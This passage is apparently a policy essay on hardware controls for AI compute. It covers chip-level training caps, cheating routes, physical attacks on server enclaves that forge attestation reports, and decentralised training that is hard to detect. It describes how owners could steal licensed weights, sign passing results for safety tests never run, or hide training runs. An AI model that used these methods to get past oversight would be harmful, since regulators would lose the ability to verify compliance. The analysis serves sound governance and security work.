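Suppose five states agree that nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Engineers write the rule as a program, four of the states sign it, and guarantee processors around the world install it. Petrie and Aarne describe how these devices could then count each model's training operations.

Before a training run, every chip switches off for long enough to clear its memory. When it restarts, its guarantee processor chooses a new session number and sets the chip's count to zero. The count rises as the chip works. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a list of every session that could have influenced the data, with the count for each. The receiving device merges this list with its own and keeps the higher count wherever a session appears in both. The total computation behind any piece of data is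 then at most

T = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

where each C is the latest count for one session on the list.

The list prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips passed along only a running total, B would report 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000. A would then add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations. With separate entries, A's list shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. For a million chips, the list takes up about 30 megabytes, small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

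Unlike a simple compute meter, the list also identifies which chips worked together. Chips running a chatbot exchange data mainly with the few others running the same copy of the model, so their totals stay low. Chips training one large model all appear on the same list. When the total reaches 10²⁶, the guarantee processors block further computation. A developer that stays below the cap can export its model with a signed statement confirming this, without having to reveal the exact total.

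A developer could try to cheat by stopping just below the cap, saving the weights, clearing the chips and loading the weights again as if they were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require an auditor to approve any large amount of incoming data, unless there was proof that the data existed some months earlier. With a three-month delay, a developer could still reach 10²⁷ FLOP through ten runs in a row, but the nine waits between them would take 27 months. The delay would also affect honest developers, who would need an auditor to inspect last week's news or recent conversations with users before training on them.

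The scheme also needs an accurate count from each chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the chip's own counters, the instructions sent to it, or its power use. The owner may be able to falsify some of these, so Petrie and Aarne also want the guarantee processor to recompute random samples.

A cap is one of the easier rules to enforce because each device needs only a short summary of what the others did. To enforce a ban on a particular training method, the devices would need a record of the operations themselves. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would add about 10 kilobytes a second to this record. For 100,000 chips, that comes to a gigabyte a second, so the devices would have to divide up the record and check it together. Nobody has worked out how to do this for most rules.

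### Prototypes, money and time

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes FlexHEG devices as conceptual and recommends pursuing simpler mechanisms, such as offline licences, in parallel. An August 2024 memo by the design's supporters, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, had predicted that a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

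*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof of concept, then under way, that used off-the-shelf parts and cost less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. It was a starting point for other researchers and was not meant to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail. This is a long way from the full design, because a device that measures power from outside can't control the chip's data.

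Dalrymple divides the design into six component problems and says they are "still not all completely solved". He is confident that engineers can write software without exploitable bugs, but less sure that they can protect the hardware from physical attack. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but concede that early versions may have to be less secure and use less sophisticated rules. Those versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras, with one network card acting as the guarantee processor for a whole server.

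Petrie and Aarne think a major outside effort would cost between $10 million and $100 million. They divide it into four projects.

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident case | 2 to 10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 12 to 44 person-years |
| Accurate record of what the chips computed | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checks of that record against the rules | 14 person-years or more |

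The total is roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. The $30 million that Ammann and Dalrymple propose would provide about $330,000 to $580,000 per person-year. That seems enough to pay specialists, though the programme would also have to manufacture and test chips. According to IFP, the programme aims to produce a prototype that works in a relevant environment. Industry would then develop the finished product. Ammann and Dalrymple want either a government programme modelled on DARPA, the US military's research agency, or a non-profit set up for this task, because scattered academic grants would probably be too slow.

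Getting the device into most of the world's AI chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, they would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Retrofitting existing servers might take two to four years if it went smoothly. Either way, the original goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 cannot be met.

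In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms and similarly concluded that compute meters, proof of training and off-switches would be the most useful for a treaty but are the least ready. A FlexHEG device that enforced a training cap would need to work as both a compute meter and an off-switch.

### Whether rivals could trust the same device

China would have good reason to suspect a guarantee processor designed in the United States, and the United States would have just as much reason to suspect a Chinese one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses several solutions. Rival states could design the device together and make each other justify every choice, which would make it harder to hide a backdoor. If they couldn't work that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless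 the two gave matching outputs. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless on its own. But a fault in either processor would stop the chip, and the circuit that compares their outputs would need a case that both blocs trusted. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's case inside the other's.

The factories would also need monitoring, since a good design doesn't help if someone alters the chips during production. Aarne and Petrie propose continuous oversight and thorough tests on about one finished device in 1,000. At that rate, the tests would include at least one altered device about 63% of the time if 1,000 had been altered, but only 0.1% of the time if just one had. Random testing therefore protects a training cap much better than it protects a model's weights, because a secret training run needs a great many altered devices, whereas one may be enough to steal the weights.

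FlexHEG's supporters have changed their minds about what a treaty would need besides checks inside the chip. In the 2024 memo, they claimed that these checks would remove the need for chip registers and human inspections. A year later, Aarne and Petrie concluded that states would need a register of chips, random inspections of data centres and chip factories, and intelligence agencies looking for cheating. States could do without the register only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof and could block every violation, and if nobody was worried about chips without them. Aarne and Petrie think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when states first rely on the system.

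So the device would add to inspections, and states have to decide whether it adds enough. It could let a state prove that it had kept to a limit without revealing how it trains its models, and it could stop a violation before it causes harm. But a state that makes its own chips could leave the agreement by producing new ones without the device. Petrie and colleagues accept that simpler methods could make FlexHEG unnecessary if the main states trusted each other enough to tolerate less secure or less private checks.

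How good the checks have to be depends partly on what a cheat could gain. Petrie and colleagues use a simple model in which an agreement holds under three conditions. Violations come to light quickly enough to keep the cheat's chance of winning the AI race at or below 75%. States think uncoordinated development has at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. They also don't value winning at much more than 1.5 times the benefit of keeping the agreement. If the agreement is worth 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth nothing, the expected value of cheating is about

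0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.0

so a state at those limits would gain almost nothing by cheating. The numbers are guesses, and a government that thought the risk of catastrophe was tiny would reach a different answer. But they suggest that checks can be useful without being perfect, provided they catch violations early.

### Checks outside the chip

Harack and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect methods. Satellite images and intelligence can reveal a large data centre or a new power supply without the other state's help, but they usually can't show what the computers are doing.

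Inspectors can use a site's power draw to estimate roughly how much computing it can do. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. At 700 watts each, the chips would draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site whose H100s drew only 7 megawatts would need almost ten months. Petrie and Aarne say that power readings are hard to falsify without physical changes to the equipment, which cameras or inspectors could look for. However, power readings won't reliably distinguish training from running a popular chatbot, and a state could divide a training run among many small sites.

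Inspectors can also interview the people who build the models. An engineer might reveal a secret project at an unregistered site, which no device on a declared chip could do. States could set up interviews fairly quickly, but Harack and colleagues don't think an agreement should depend on them alone. People can lie, and a government can pressure its own scientists. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to watch for less direct signs too, such as sudden changes in the habits of a rival's AI researchers.

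Harack and colleagues propose checking the computation itself by monitoring the network instead of adding new features to the AI chips. Both states would inspect the servers and ensure that all traffic passed through approved network devices. These devices would record fingerprints of the data without revealing it. The state under inspection would later send the data to a data centre that both states had verified. A program there would confirm that the data matched the fingerprints, re-run parts of the computation, and report only whether the state had followed the rules.

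The states would still have to trust some hardware, but they could choose hardware that is easier to check. Network devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rivals could make them together in an older factory, whereas nobody can examine the entire structure of a leading AI chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think states might design, build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months, while new features inside the chip would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Several months seems optimistic for a worldwide system, and the researchers acknowledge many unanswered questions about the difficulty, cost and time of monitoring networks at scale. For most agreements, they estimate what states could verify now and after five years of serious effort.

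| Agreement | Verifiable now | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge or chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating work in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Weapons are hard to check because they move around and no military wants a rival to examine them. For secret military data centres, Harack and colleagues suggest studying whether inspectors could check computers housed in shipping containers. The owner would then move the containers to an undisclosed place, and some monitoring would continue.

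Like the network scheme, the fastest version of FlexHEG uses a network card, and its first cases would rely on seals and cameras. The main difference is that FlexHEG can stop the chip, whereas the network scheme detects a violation and leaves the response to governments. Detection within a few weeks might be enough for a training run that lasts months, but it would be too late for a violation that takes one server a few hours, such as removing a model's safeguards.

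In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. If it led to a limit on large training runs within the next year or two, they would have to check compliance mainly with inspectors, power readings, chip registries and intelligence. They might also use the enclaves in existing chips to check narrower claims, such as whether a model had passed an agreed test.

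## Physical attacks by the chip's owner

In an ordinary cloud, a machine's owner wants its protections to work and guards it against outsiders. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes Google data centres with armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. An outsider has very little chance of touching a server there.

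In AI governance, the chip often has to restrain its own owner, as with exported chips or chips held by rival states, so the people guarding it work for the attacker. The owner can take a chip to a laboratory, spend months on it, and ruin dozens of others while learning how to open one.

### Three attacks from late 2025

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on the enclaves in server processors.

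- Battering RAM: with a part costing less than €50 and limited physical access to a server's motherboard, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers, KU Leuven announced.
- WireTap: with less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to a server, researchers obtained a key that let them forge reports from an older type of Intel enclave.
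- TEE.fail: with less than $1,000 of equipment, physical access and control of the server's operating system, Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, obtained such a key from Intel's newer enclaves and passed Nvidia's attestation while running work with no protection.

TEE.fail matters most for AI, although the team did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip. Nvidia's scheme relies on the enclave in the server's main processor, so once the team could forge that processor's report, it could present a genuine report from an Nvidia chip in another computer as if that chip were in its own server. The equipment also cost much less than the roughly $170,000 that earlier work had estimated for this kind of attack.

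### What the chip makers promise

In its *TEE.fail* (2025) notice, Intel says it still considers such attacks out of scope. After the two earlier attacks, Intel said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fixes, for the same reason. In its published threat model, Nvidia promises resistance to basic physical attacks but excludes sophisticated ones. When a hobbyist can afford the equipment, it is hard to say whether an attack is basic or sophisticated.

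The security expert Bruce Schneier finds this position unsatisfying. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) writes that physical access is exactly the threat that enclaves are supposed to address. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's enclaves before moving to Apple, takes a different view in a quote in the Ritual engineer's post. She thinks it is a mistake to treat the host as wholly untrusted, and that enclaves are useful because they make it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data. That benefit is of little use to a government that wants to restrain a hostile owner, so anyone who builds such controls on today's enclaves has to add the missing physical protection.

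According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors through an update. Part of the difficulty is scale. The earlier design for personal computers protected 512 megabytes of memory, while server enclaves have to protect up to a terabyte, and the newer design gave up some protection to reach that size. The Battering RAM researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a defence would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption. Intel recommends an optional setting on its two newest generations of server processor as additional protection against Battering RAM, but TEE.fail affects both generations.

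AMD may have gone further in its next server processors, code-named Venice, whose new features include mitigations for physical attacks, according to StorageReview. TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* reports that AMD was aiming to launch the top model in the last quarter of 2026 and the full range in 2027. AMD's own feature list mentions the mitigations only in a short phrase, so it isn't clear whether they would stop TEE.fail. AMD has occasionally addressed attacks that, like TEE.fail, fall outside its threat model. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes firmware fixes, released in December 2025, for another such physical attack.

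### What one stolen key can do

A remote verifier sees only the signed report, so anyone who has the key can sign a report with any contents and it will still pass the verifier's check. According to the Ritual engineer's post, the TEE.fail team forged a report with nonsensical software fingerprints, and Intel's verification gave it the highest trust level.

Even a genuine report from one of these processors doesn't show who has the machine. According to the post, anyone can run Google's published firmware at home and get a report that looks just like one from a Google data centre.

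A client that has licensed a model's encrypted weights could extract the attestation key from one server and use it to forge a report that the server is running an approved enclave. The developer's key broker would then send the key that decrypts the weights, and the client could copy them to any number of machines. A company facing a safety test could use an extracted attestation key to sign a passing score for a test it never ran. It would also obtain the regulator's secret questions, because the regulator releases them in response to the same kind of report.

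An attack on one machine does more damage when many machines share the same secret. Chuang and colleagues studied Secret, a blockchain network that kept one master key in the enclaves of all its validating computers. Extracting a key from a single enclave was enough to obtain the master key and read the whole network's confidential data.

According to the Ritual engineer, having more operators run the same computation makes the result more trustworthy, because one honest operator is enough to expose a false one. But it also makes a shared secret harder to protect, because any operator can leak it. If a developer licensed its weights to 100 independent sites, and each had a 1% chance of breaking into its own server, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%.

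### Revoking keys and vouching for owners

Giving every chip its own key limits the damage from a theft. An attacker who steals one server's key can impersonate only that server, and the manufacturer can revoke the key without affecting other chips. If a thousand machines suddenly reported under one identity, a verifier that kept records would detect it.

But the manufacturer has to learn of the theft first. KU Leuven says Battering RAM can leave no trace, and a careful thief would send only plausible reports. The theft may also have happened years before the processor was installed, for example if the processor was second-hand, as Elod, a user on Intel's support forum, points out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*.

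Resetting a processor can give it a new identity. This would help a buyer who had physically secured the server and wanted to replace a key that a previous owner might have copied, but it would not restrain an owner who had broken into the processor once and could do so again. Revocation has the same limit, and it can't recover weights that have already leaked.

Intel is also developing signed statements of who owns a machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a draft format that ties one processor's identity to a named owner, such as a cloud company. The format has no built-in way to withdraw a statement early, so each statement has an expiry date. Intel's software sets this date five years ahead by default, though the draft recommends shorter periods. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, has announced the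 first version of a tool for preparing the statements.

A developer could use signed statements about who owns a server to send its weights only to servers that a reputable cloud company vouches for. Many blockchain networks have made a similar choice since the attacks. According to the Ritual engineer's post, every network that published a response either already restricted who could run its machines or started to. This is sensible, but it means trusting the owner again, which enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary. Even an accurate signed statement that a server belongs to a smuggler's customer would give nobody more reason to believe the server's reports.

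### Three kinds of attacker

Ansari argues that calling a chip "tamper-proof" means little without saying whom it has to withstand, and separates attackers into three tiers.

| Attacker | Realistic attacks | What protection has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding fees or reports | Altering weakly protected firmware, disguising workloads, exploiting flaws in licence checks | Make cheating cost more than complying |
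| Well-resourced groups outside government | Physical attacks on selected chips, with tools anyone can buy | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| States | Laboratory work on individual chips, or a backdoor added during design or production | Leave evidence that an inspector can find |

Ansari thinks current techniques, such as signed firmware and properly enforced secure start-up, can in principle defend against the companies. The other tiers are harder to defend against. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Ansari also doubts that the security blocks proposed for embedded off-switches could withstand a well-resourced group. The proposed design allows each block about 40,000 transistors, which seems to leave little room for the defences that smartcards and payment terminals need. A sealed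 case has an advantage because its designers can concentrate their defences on one boundary.

The tiers are a good way to organise the problem, but TEE.fail seems to make the distinction between the first two less reliable. Ansari expects companies to attack mainly through software, presumably because physical attacks take more money and skill. But TEE.fail needs only $1,000 of second-hand equipment, which a company with a rack of AI servers can easily afford. The law may still deter such a company, since its staff might report it and a court can seize its assets.

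### Whether attacks scale to thousands of chips

Ansari also claims that physical attacks by states do not scale, because altering or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible. A simple sum helps to test this. If finding an attack costs R and repeating it costs c per chip, an attack on n chips costs

total = R + n × c

Ansari claims that c is large, which seems right for work in a specialised laboratory. If one machine takes two weeks per chip, it could process about 25 chips a year, so altering 10,000 chips in a year would take 400 such machines and the experts to run them.

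A simpler attack could be much cheaper to repeat. If two technicians needed one day per chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would take 20,000 person-days, or about 80 person-years. At $100,000 per person-year, the labour would cost $8 million. If the chips cost $30,000 each, that would add less than 3% to the $300 million the owner paid for them. These figures are illustrative, since no AI chip yet has an operating licence to break. But equipment costs for one kind of attack on enclaves fell from $170,000 to under $1,000, so a defence that relies on attacks staying expensive could become less effective over time.

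A flaw that all the chips share is even worse, because c is then close to zero. Rohlf (2024), a security engineer's essay on these proposals, argues that the central test of a design is whether the cost of defeating it grows at least in proportion to the number of chips. A design with a software bug common to every chip fails that test, but one that forces an attacker to extract a unique key from each chip with custom equipment comes much closer to passing.

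AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes such a bug, a firmware flaw that could compromise enclaves on some recent AMD processors. AMD can fix the flaw with an update, and a verifier can then refuse reports from machines that haven't installed the update. Refusing reports wouldn't help if a flaw let the owner bypass a firmware off-switch entirely, because the chip could then run without anyone's approval.

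How much scale protects also depends on what the attacker wants.

| Aim | How many machines the attacker must break |
|---|---|
| Copy a model's encrypted weights | One |
| Fake a safety test | One, or the few that run the test |
| Fake the location of smuggled chips | Every chip whose location is faked |
| Run chips without operating licences | Every chip in use |
| Exceed a training cap in secret | A large share of the chips in the run |

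Ansari's claim is therefore much more reassuring for licences and training caps than for weights. Ansari considers a supply-chain backdoor the more serious threat from states, since it could spread through a whole production run. According to StorageReview, AMD's Venice processors will carry a manufacturing history that others can check remotely. That could help reveal a substitution in the supply chain, but it wouldn't show that the original design was free of backdoors.

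### Tamper-evidence and inspection

If a state can open any chip given enough time, a more modest aim is to make sure it can't do so unnoticed. The International Atomic Energy Agency can't physically prevent a country from diverting nuclear material, but its seals, cameras and accounting records make diversion hard to hide. CNAS calls tamper-evident chips a promising and relatively feasible next step, with full tamper-proofing to follow in later generations to reduce the need for inspections.

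Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of opening every server. If the owner of a site with 100,000 chips had altered 1% of them, examining 300 at random would find at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. Like the factory tests that Aarne and Petrie propose, sampling would work much better against a secret training run than against the theft of a model's weights, which may take only one altered chip.

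The calculation assumes that an examination always reveals tampering. This is doubtful for today's servers, given KU Leuven's claim that Battering RAM leaves no trace. The Ritual engineer argues that such attacks are hard to conceal in practice, because someone has to get the equipment past the guards, install it and retrieve the data, and several people will know. That argument applies to an intruder in Google's data centre, but when the owner is the attacker, those people all work for the owner, and the best hope of detecting the attack is that one of them reports it.

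Servers would need cases or seals designed to be permanently marked by tampering. Seals would also keep inspections affordable. Cutting a chip open to examine its circuits destroys it, so at $30,000 each, cutting open a sample of 300 would destroy $9 million worth of chips, and the owner would object. Inspectors could instead check the seals on all 300 and cut open only a few.

The inspectors also have to choose the sample themselves from a complete register of chips, and check each chip's identity against the register in case the owner has swapped it. They have to visit often enough, too. Visits every three months might catch a four-month training run, but an owner that altered chips the day after a visit could use them for almost three months before the next one. The method also depends on the owner letting inspectors in. Someone who buys smuggled chips in a country that refuses inspections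 has no reason to worry about a broken seal, so exported chips that end up there would still need strong resistance to tampering.

### Consoles, phones and payment cards

Companies have been selling locked hardware to people who want to unlock it for decades, and the results are mixed.

Game consoles are probably the closest comparison to AI chips with built-in controls, because the owner has the device at home and can gain from breaking it. Sony's PlayStation 3 held out for about four years, until hackers showed in December 2010 that a mistake in Sony's signatures let them calculate its private signing key. Nintendo's Switch lasted about a year before researchers published a flaw in the start-up code built into its processor. Nintendo could correct the flaw in new consoles but not in the millions it had already sold. In both cases one mistake affected every console, so owners didn't need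 a laboratory to break their own.

Phones have done somewhat better. Rohlf notes that the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects the phone's secrets, has largely held up in recent years. But in 2019 a researcher published a permanent flaw in the start-up code of iPhones sold from 2011 to 2017. The flaw let someone holding the phone run software that Apple hadn't approved, though it didn't by itself reveal the enclave's secrets. Intel's enclaves have a poorer record. Ansari lists several attacks on an earlier version, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt, as a warning that such designs are hard to secure in practice.

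Bank cards and payment terminals have held up well enough for daily use, partly because their designers devote chip area and power to resisting physical attacks. These devices also face easier conditions than an AI chip. A bank card protects one account, and the card expires after a few years and can be cancelled by the bank within minutes. The cardholder usually wants it to stay secure. Pay-television cards used similar technology, but many of their holders wanted free channels. Pirates broke the cards repeatedly in the 1990s, and broadcasters had to keep sending out new ones.

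AI chips would be a more valuable target than iPhones or game consoles. Rohlf expects anyone trying to get around export controls to invest far more than people who unlock iPhones. But a lock on an AI chip wouldn't have to last forever. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips remain useful for the most advanced training for roughly three to four years after newer designs replace them. A lock that lasted as long as the PlayStation 3's would cover much of that time, while one that lasted only as long as the Switch's would fail while the chips were still close to their peak value.

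Nobody knows which of these an AI chip would resemble, because hackers have had much less opportunity and reason to attack one. CNAS suggested a public prize for finding flaws in the security hardware of today's AI chips. It also proposed letting companies export chips to riskier countries only as the chips' security features improved, so that any failure would be discovered where it did the least harm.

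## What controls on chips do not reach

Even an unbreakable hardware control could act only on what a chip can measure. In his 2024 critique of hardware mechanisms, Heim argued that none of them can distinguish good AI from bad AI, because the chip performs the same operations for both. He wanted designers to start with a threat, work out what assurance would address it, and only then look for a mechanism to provide that assurance.

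Suppose a regulator is worried that a company will secretly train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The regulator would want assurance that no group of chips had done that much undeclared work on one job. In principle, a register of chips, tamper-evident cases, and meters that record both how much work each chip did and which chips worked together could provide it.

Now suppose the threat is a fraudster who uses a model with 8 billion parameters to write emails that trick pensioners. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so an email of 500 tokens takes

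2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 500 = 8 × 10¹² FLOP

An H100 can do the computation needed to write a fraudulent email in about a fiftieth of a second, and an honest email of the same length from a bank takes the same amount of computation. Nothing a chip counts can show what the text means, so those counts cannot provide assurance that the chip isn't being used for fraud.

Ansari cites work by Puri which found that models well below current thresholds can pose significant risks, but that a threshold low enough to block them would disrupt a lot of ordinary research and business. Most hardware proposals therefore concentrate on large training runs. But a capability that requires an enormous run today may require a much smaller one in a few years.

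### Falling compute needs

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation, for example by removing duplicated text from the training data. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that first took C₀ will take

C = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

after t years. With g = 3, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, 1,000 chips could do that in about 107 days, whereas the original run would have taken them almost eight years. A thousand H100s draw less than a megawatt before cooling, so the site would be much harder to notice than one with 100,000.

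The result depends heavily on g. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports an estimate that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance has halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

| Halving time | Yearly improvement | Needed after three years | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 505 days |
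| 8.4 months | 2.7 times | 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 148 days |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 107 days |
| 4.5 months | 6.3 times | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 11 days |

At these rates, the compute needed for a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 15 months to four years. The true range is probably wider, since Tadepalli notes that estimates from different sources differ by an order of magnitude.

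Part of the disagreement is about scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses an earlier estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. For very small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the improvement over the same period may have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips. Most of the gain at large scale came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from better balancing model size and the amount of training data.

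That makes a smooth forecast risky, because the next three years could bring another change of that size or none. It also suggests that people with few chips benefit less from new methods than large companies do. How much less is unclear for runs of around 10²⁴ FLOP, which are far larger than those in the experiments. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes a more direct approach by looking for newer models that match older ones with less computation, but its data cover too narrow a range of starting models to show whether the benefit depends on scale.

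Rising spending complicates the choice of threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because ordinary commercial models are outgrowing the current one. But a regulator worried about a fixed danger, such as help with biological weapons, would need to lower the threshold every year, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes.

A developer can also save computation by distillation, training a small model on a large model's answers. Ansari describes a loophole in which a company trains a large "teacher" model, never releases it, and sells a small model distilled from it that falls below the legal threshold. Meters in the chips would help here by recording the teacher's training, but they would help much less if the teacher were another company's model that anyone could query over the internet.

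### Training over ordinary internet links

Chips in a large training run normally exchange data constantly over very fast cables, which is one reason to expect them to be in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two ways this is changing. One developer may spread a run across several data centres, or many volunteers may contribute machines to a shared run. Either can make training harder to detect and shut down.

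The largest volunteer training run, by its developers' account, produced a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how up to 20 participants at a time each trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps without communicating. Each participant then compared its new weights with the old ones and sent the others only the largest changes, about one in 64, rounded to 2 bits each, which made each update 146 times smaller. It saved the changes it left out and added them to later updates.

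A round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the share of time the chips spent computing was

20 ÷ (20 + 70/60) ≈ 94.5%

These figures may be optimistic for a home or office connection. A compressed update for this model is about 2 gigabytes, and each participant has to download up to 19. Downloading 19 would take about ten minutes on the 500-megabit link that Lidin and colleagues assume. That 500-megabit limit may apply to each chip rather than each machine. If a whole machine shared one such link, its chips would spend roughly two thirds of their time computing, which is still enough for the method to be practical.

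In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Pluralis-8B on much more modest equipment: 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. Each machine held only one section of the model, so no contributor had the complete weights.

The table estimates the computation as 6 × parameters × training tokens, a standard approximation.

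| Run | Parameters | Machines | Training computation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants, with at least eight B200s each | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330, mostly consumer machines | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 63% of a central H100 cluster's |

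All three are small by the standards of leading developers. Covenant-72B used about 1/200 of the computation of a 10²⁶ FLOP run and performed about as well as Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 model from 2023. The Pluralis network would have needed about 1.3 million machines to do 10²⁶ FLOP in 40 days, assuming it stayed as efficient as it grew.

Researchers are still improving methods for training models across separate machines. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes training a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate chips with 48 gigabytes of memory each, with results comparable to those of centralized training. *SPICE* (2026), published in November, reports a way for each machine to exchange less data with more partners, which limits the loss of quality as a network grows.

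This weakens some hardware controls more than others. It is bad for RAND's Fixed Set, which relies on slow links between pods. With Covenant's compression, one pod's update for a 405-billion-parameter model would shrink from 810 gigabytes to about 11, and a 1-gigabyte-per-second link could carry it in 11 seconds instead of 13 minutes. Inspectors who look for large buildings or steady network traffic would also have trouble finding training runs. A run could disguise its communications by synchronising rarely, and Ansari mentions that INTELLECT-1's machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

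Operating licences would be less affected, because each chip checks its own licence wherever it is. A licensing law would cover data-centre chips like the B200s that Covenant's participants used, but probably not the gaming cards that Pluralis contributors used.

Kryś and colleagues also warn that a decentralised run might have no single point where a government could stop it. The two 2026 runs still depended on central services. One service admitted every new machine to the Pluralis run, and Covenant's participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare, an American internet company. A court order to either service could have disrupted the training without any change to the chips. A group that expected such an order could try to replace these services, but it would then find it harder to keep out participants who sent false updates.

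### Computation at the point of use

A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it compute for longer on each question. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. A model that finds a working attack on a piece of software in 2% of attempts would have about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Repeated attempts help only when someone can recognise a correct answer, which is often easy in hacking because an attack can be tested by running it.

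A cap on training would miss this extra capability. A limit on how many chips can work together wouldn't stop it either, because the 100 attempts can run on 100 unconnected machines, or one after another on the same machine. Training may also become harder to tell apart from use. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model spends much of its training generating answers for a program to grade, which resembles ordinary use. Ansari suggests that a guarantee processor's records might one day support rules on use as well as training, but finds no complete proposal for governing computation at this stage.

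The computation available for use may matter even more if AI systems take over AI research. Tadepalli models a world where the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed while AI does more of the research, and asks whether progress could keep accelerating anyway. In the model, it does so only if

min(r_E, r_C) > 1

When total research effort doubles, the research labour that AI can supply from the fixed chips doubles r_E times, and the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research doubles r_C times. Research output can't rise much unless there is enough AI labour and enough tasks are automated that people are no longer a bottleneck.

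Tadepalli estimates r_E at 1.07 and r_C at 3.45, but the ranges for both are wide and include values below 1. Progress accelerated in 49% of simulations overall, in 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency gains, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. A treaty that froze the world's stock of chips might therefore not stop AI progress from speeding up.

However, the model covers only the computation needed to run automated researchers, not the computation they would need to train new models or test their ideas. If a shortage of computation for training and testing held research back, a limit on chips would slow it more than the simulations suggest.

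Much everyday use of AI doesn't need a data centre. A model with 32 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. CNAS wants hardware mechanisms mainly on data-centre chips, and considers limited ones on consumer cards useful only if governments also restrict exports of those cards. That limit is reasonable for an already ambitious plan, but it means the controls would not reach a fraudster who runs a model on a gaming card.

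### Old chips, new chips and Chinese chips

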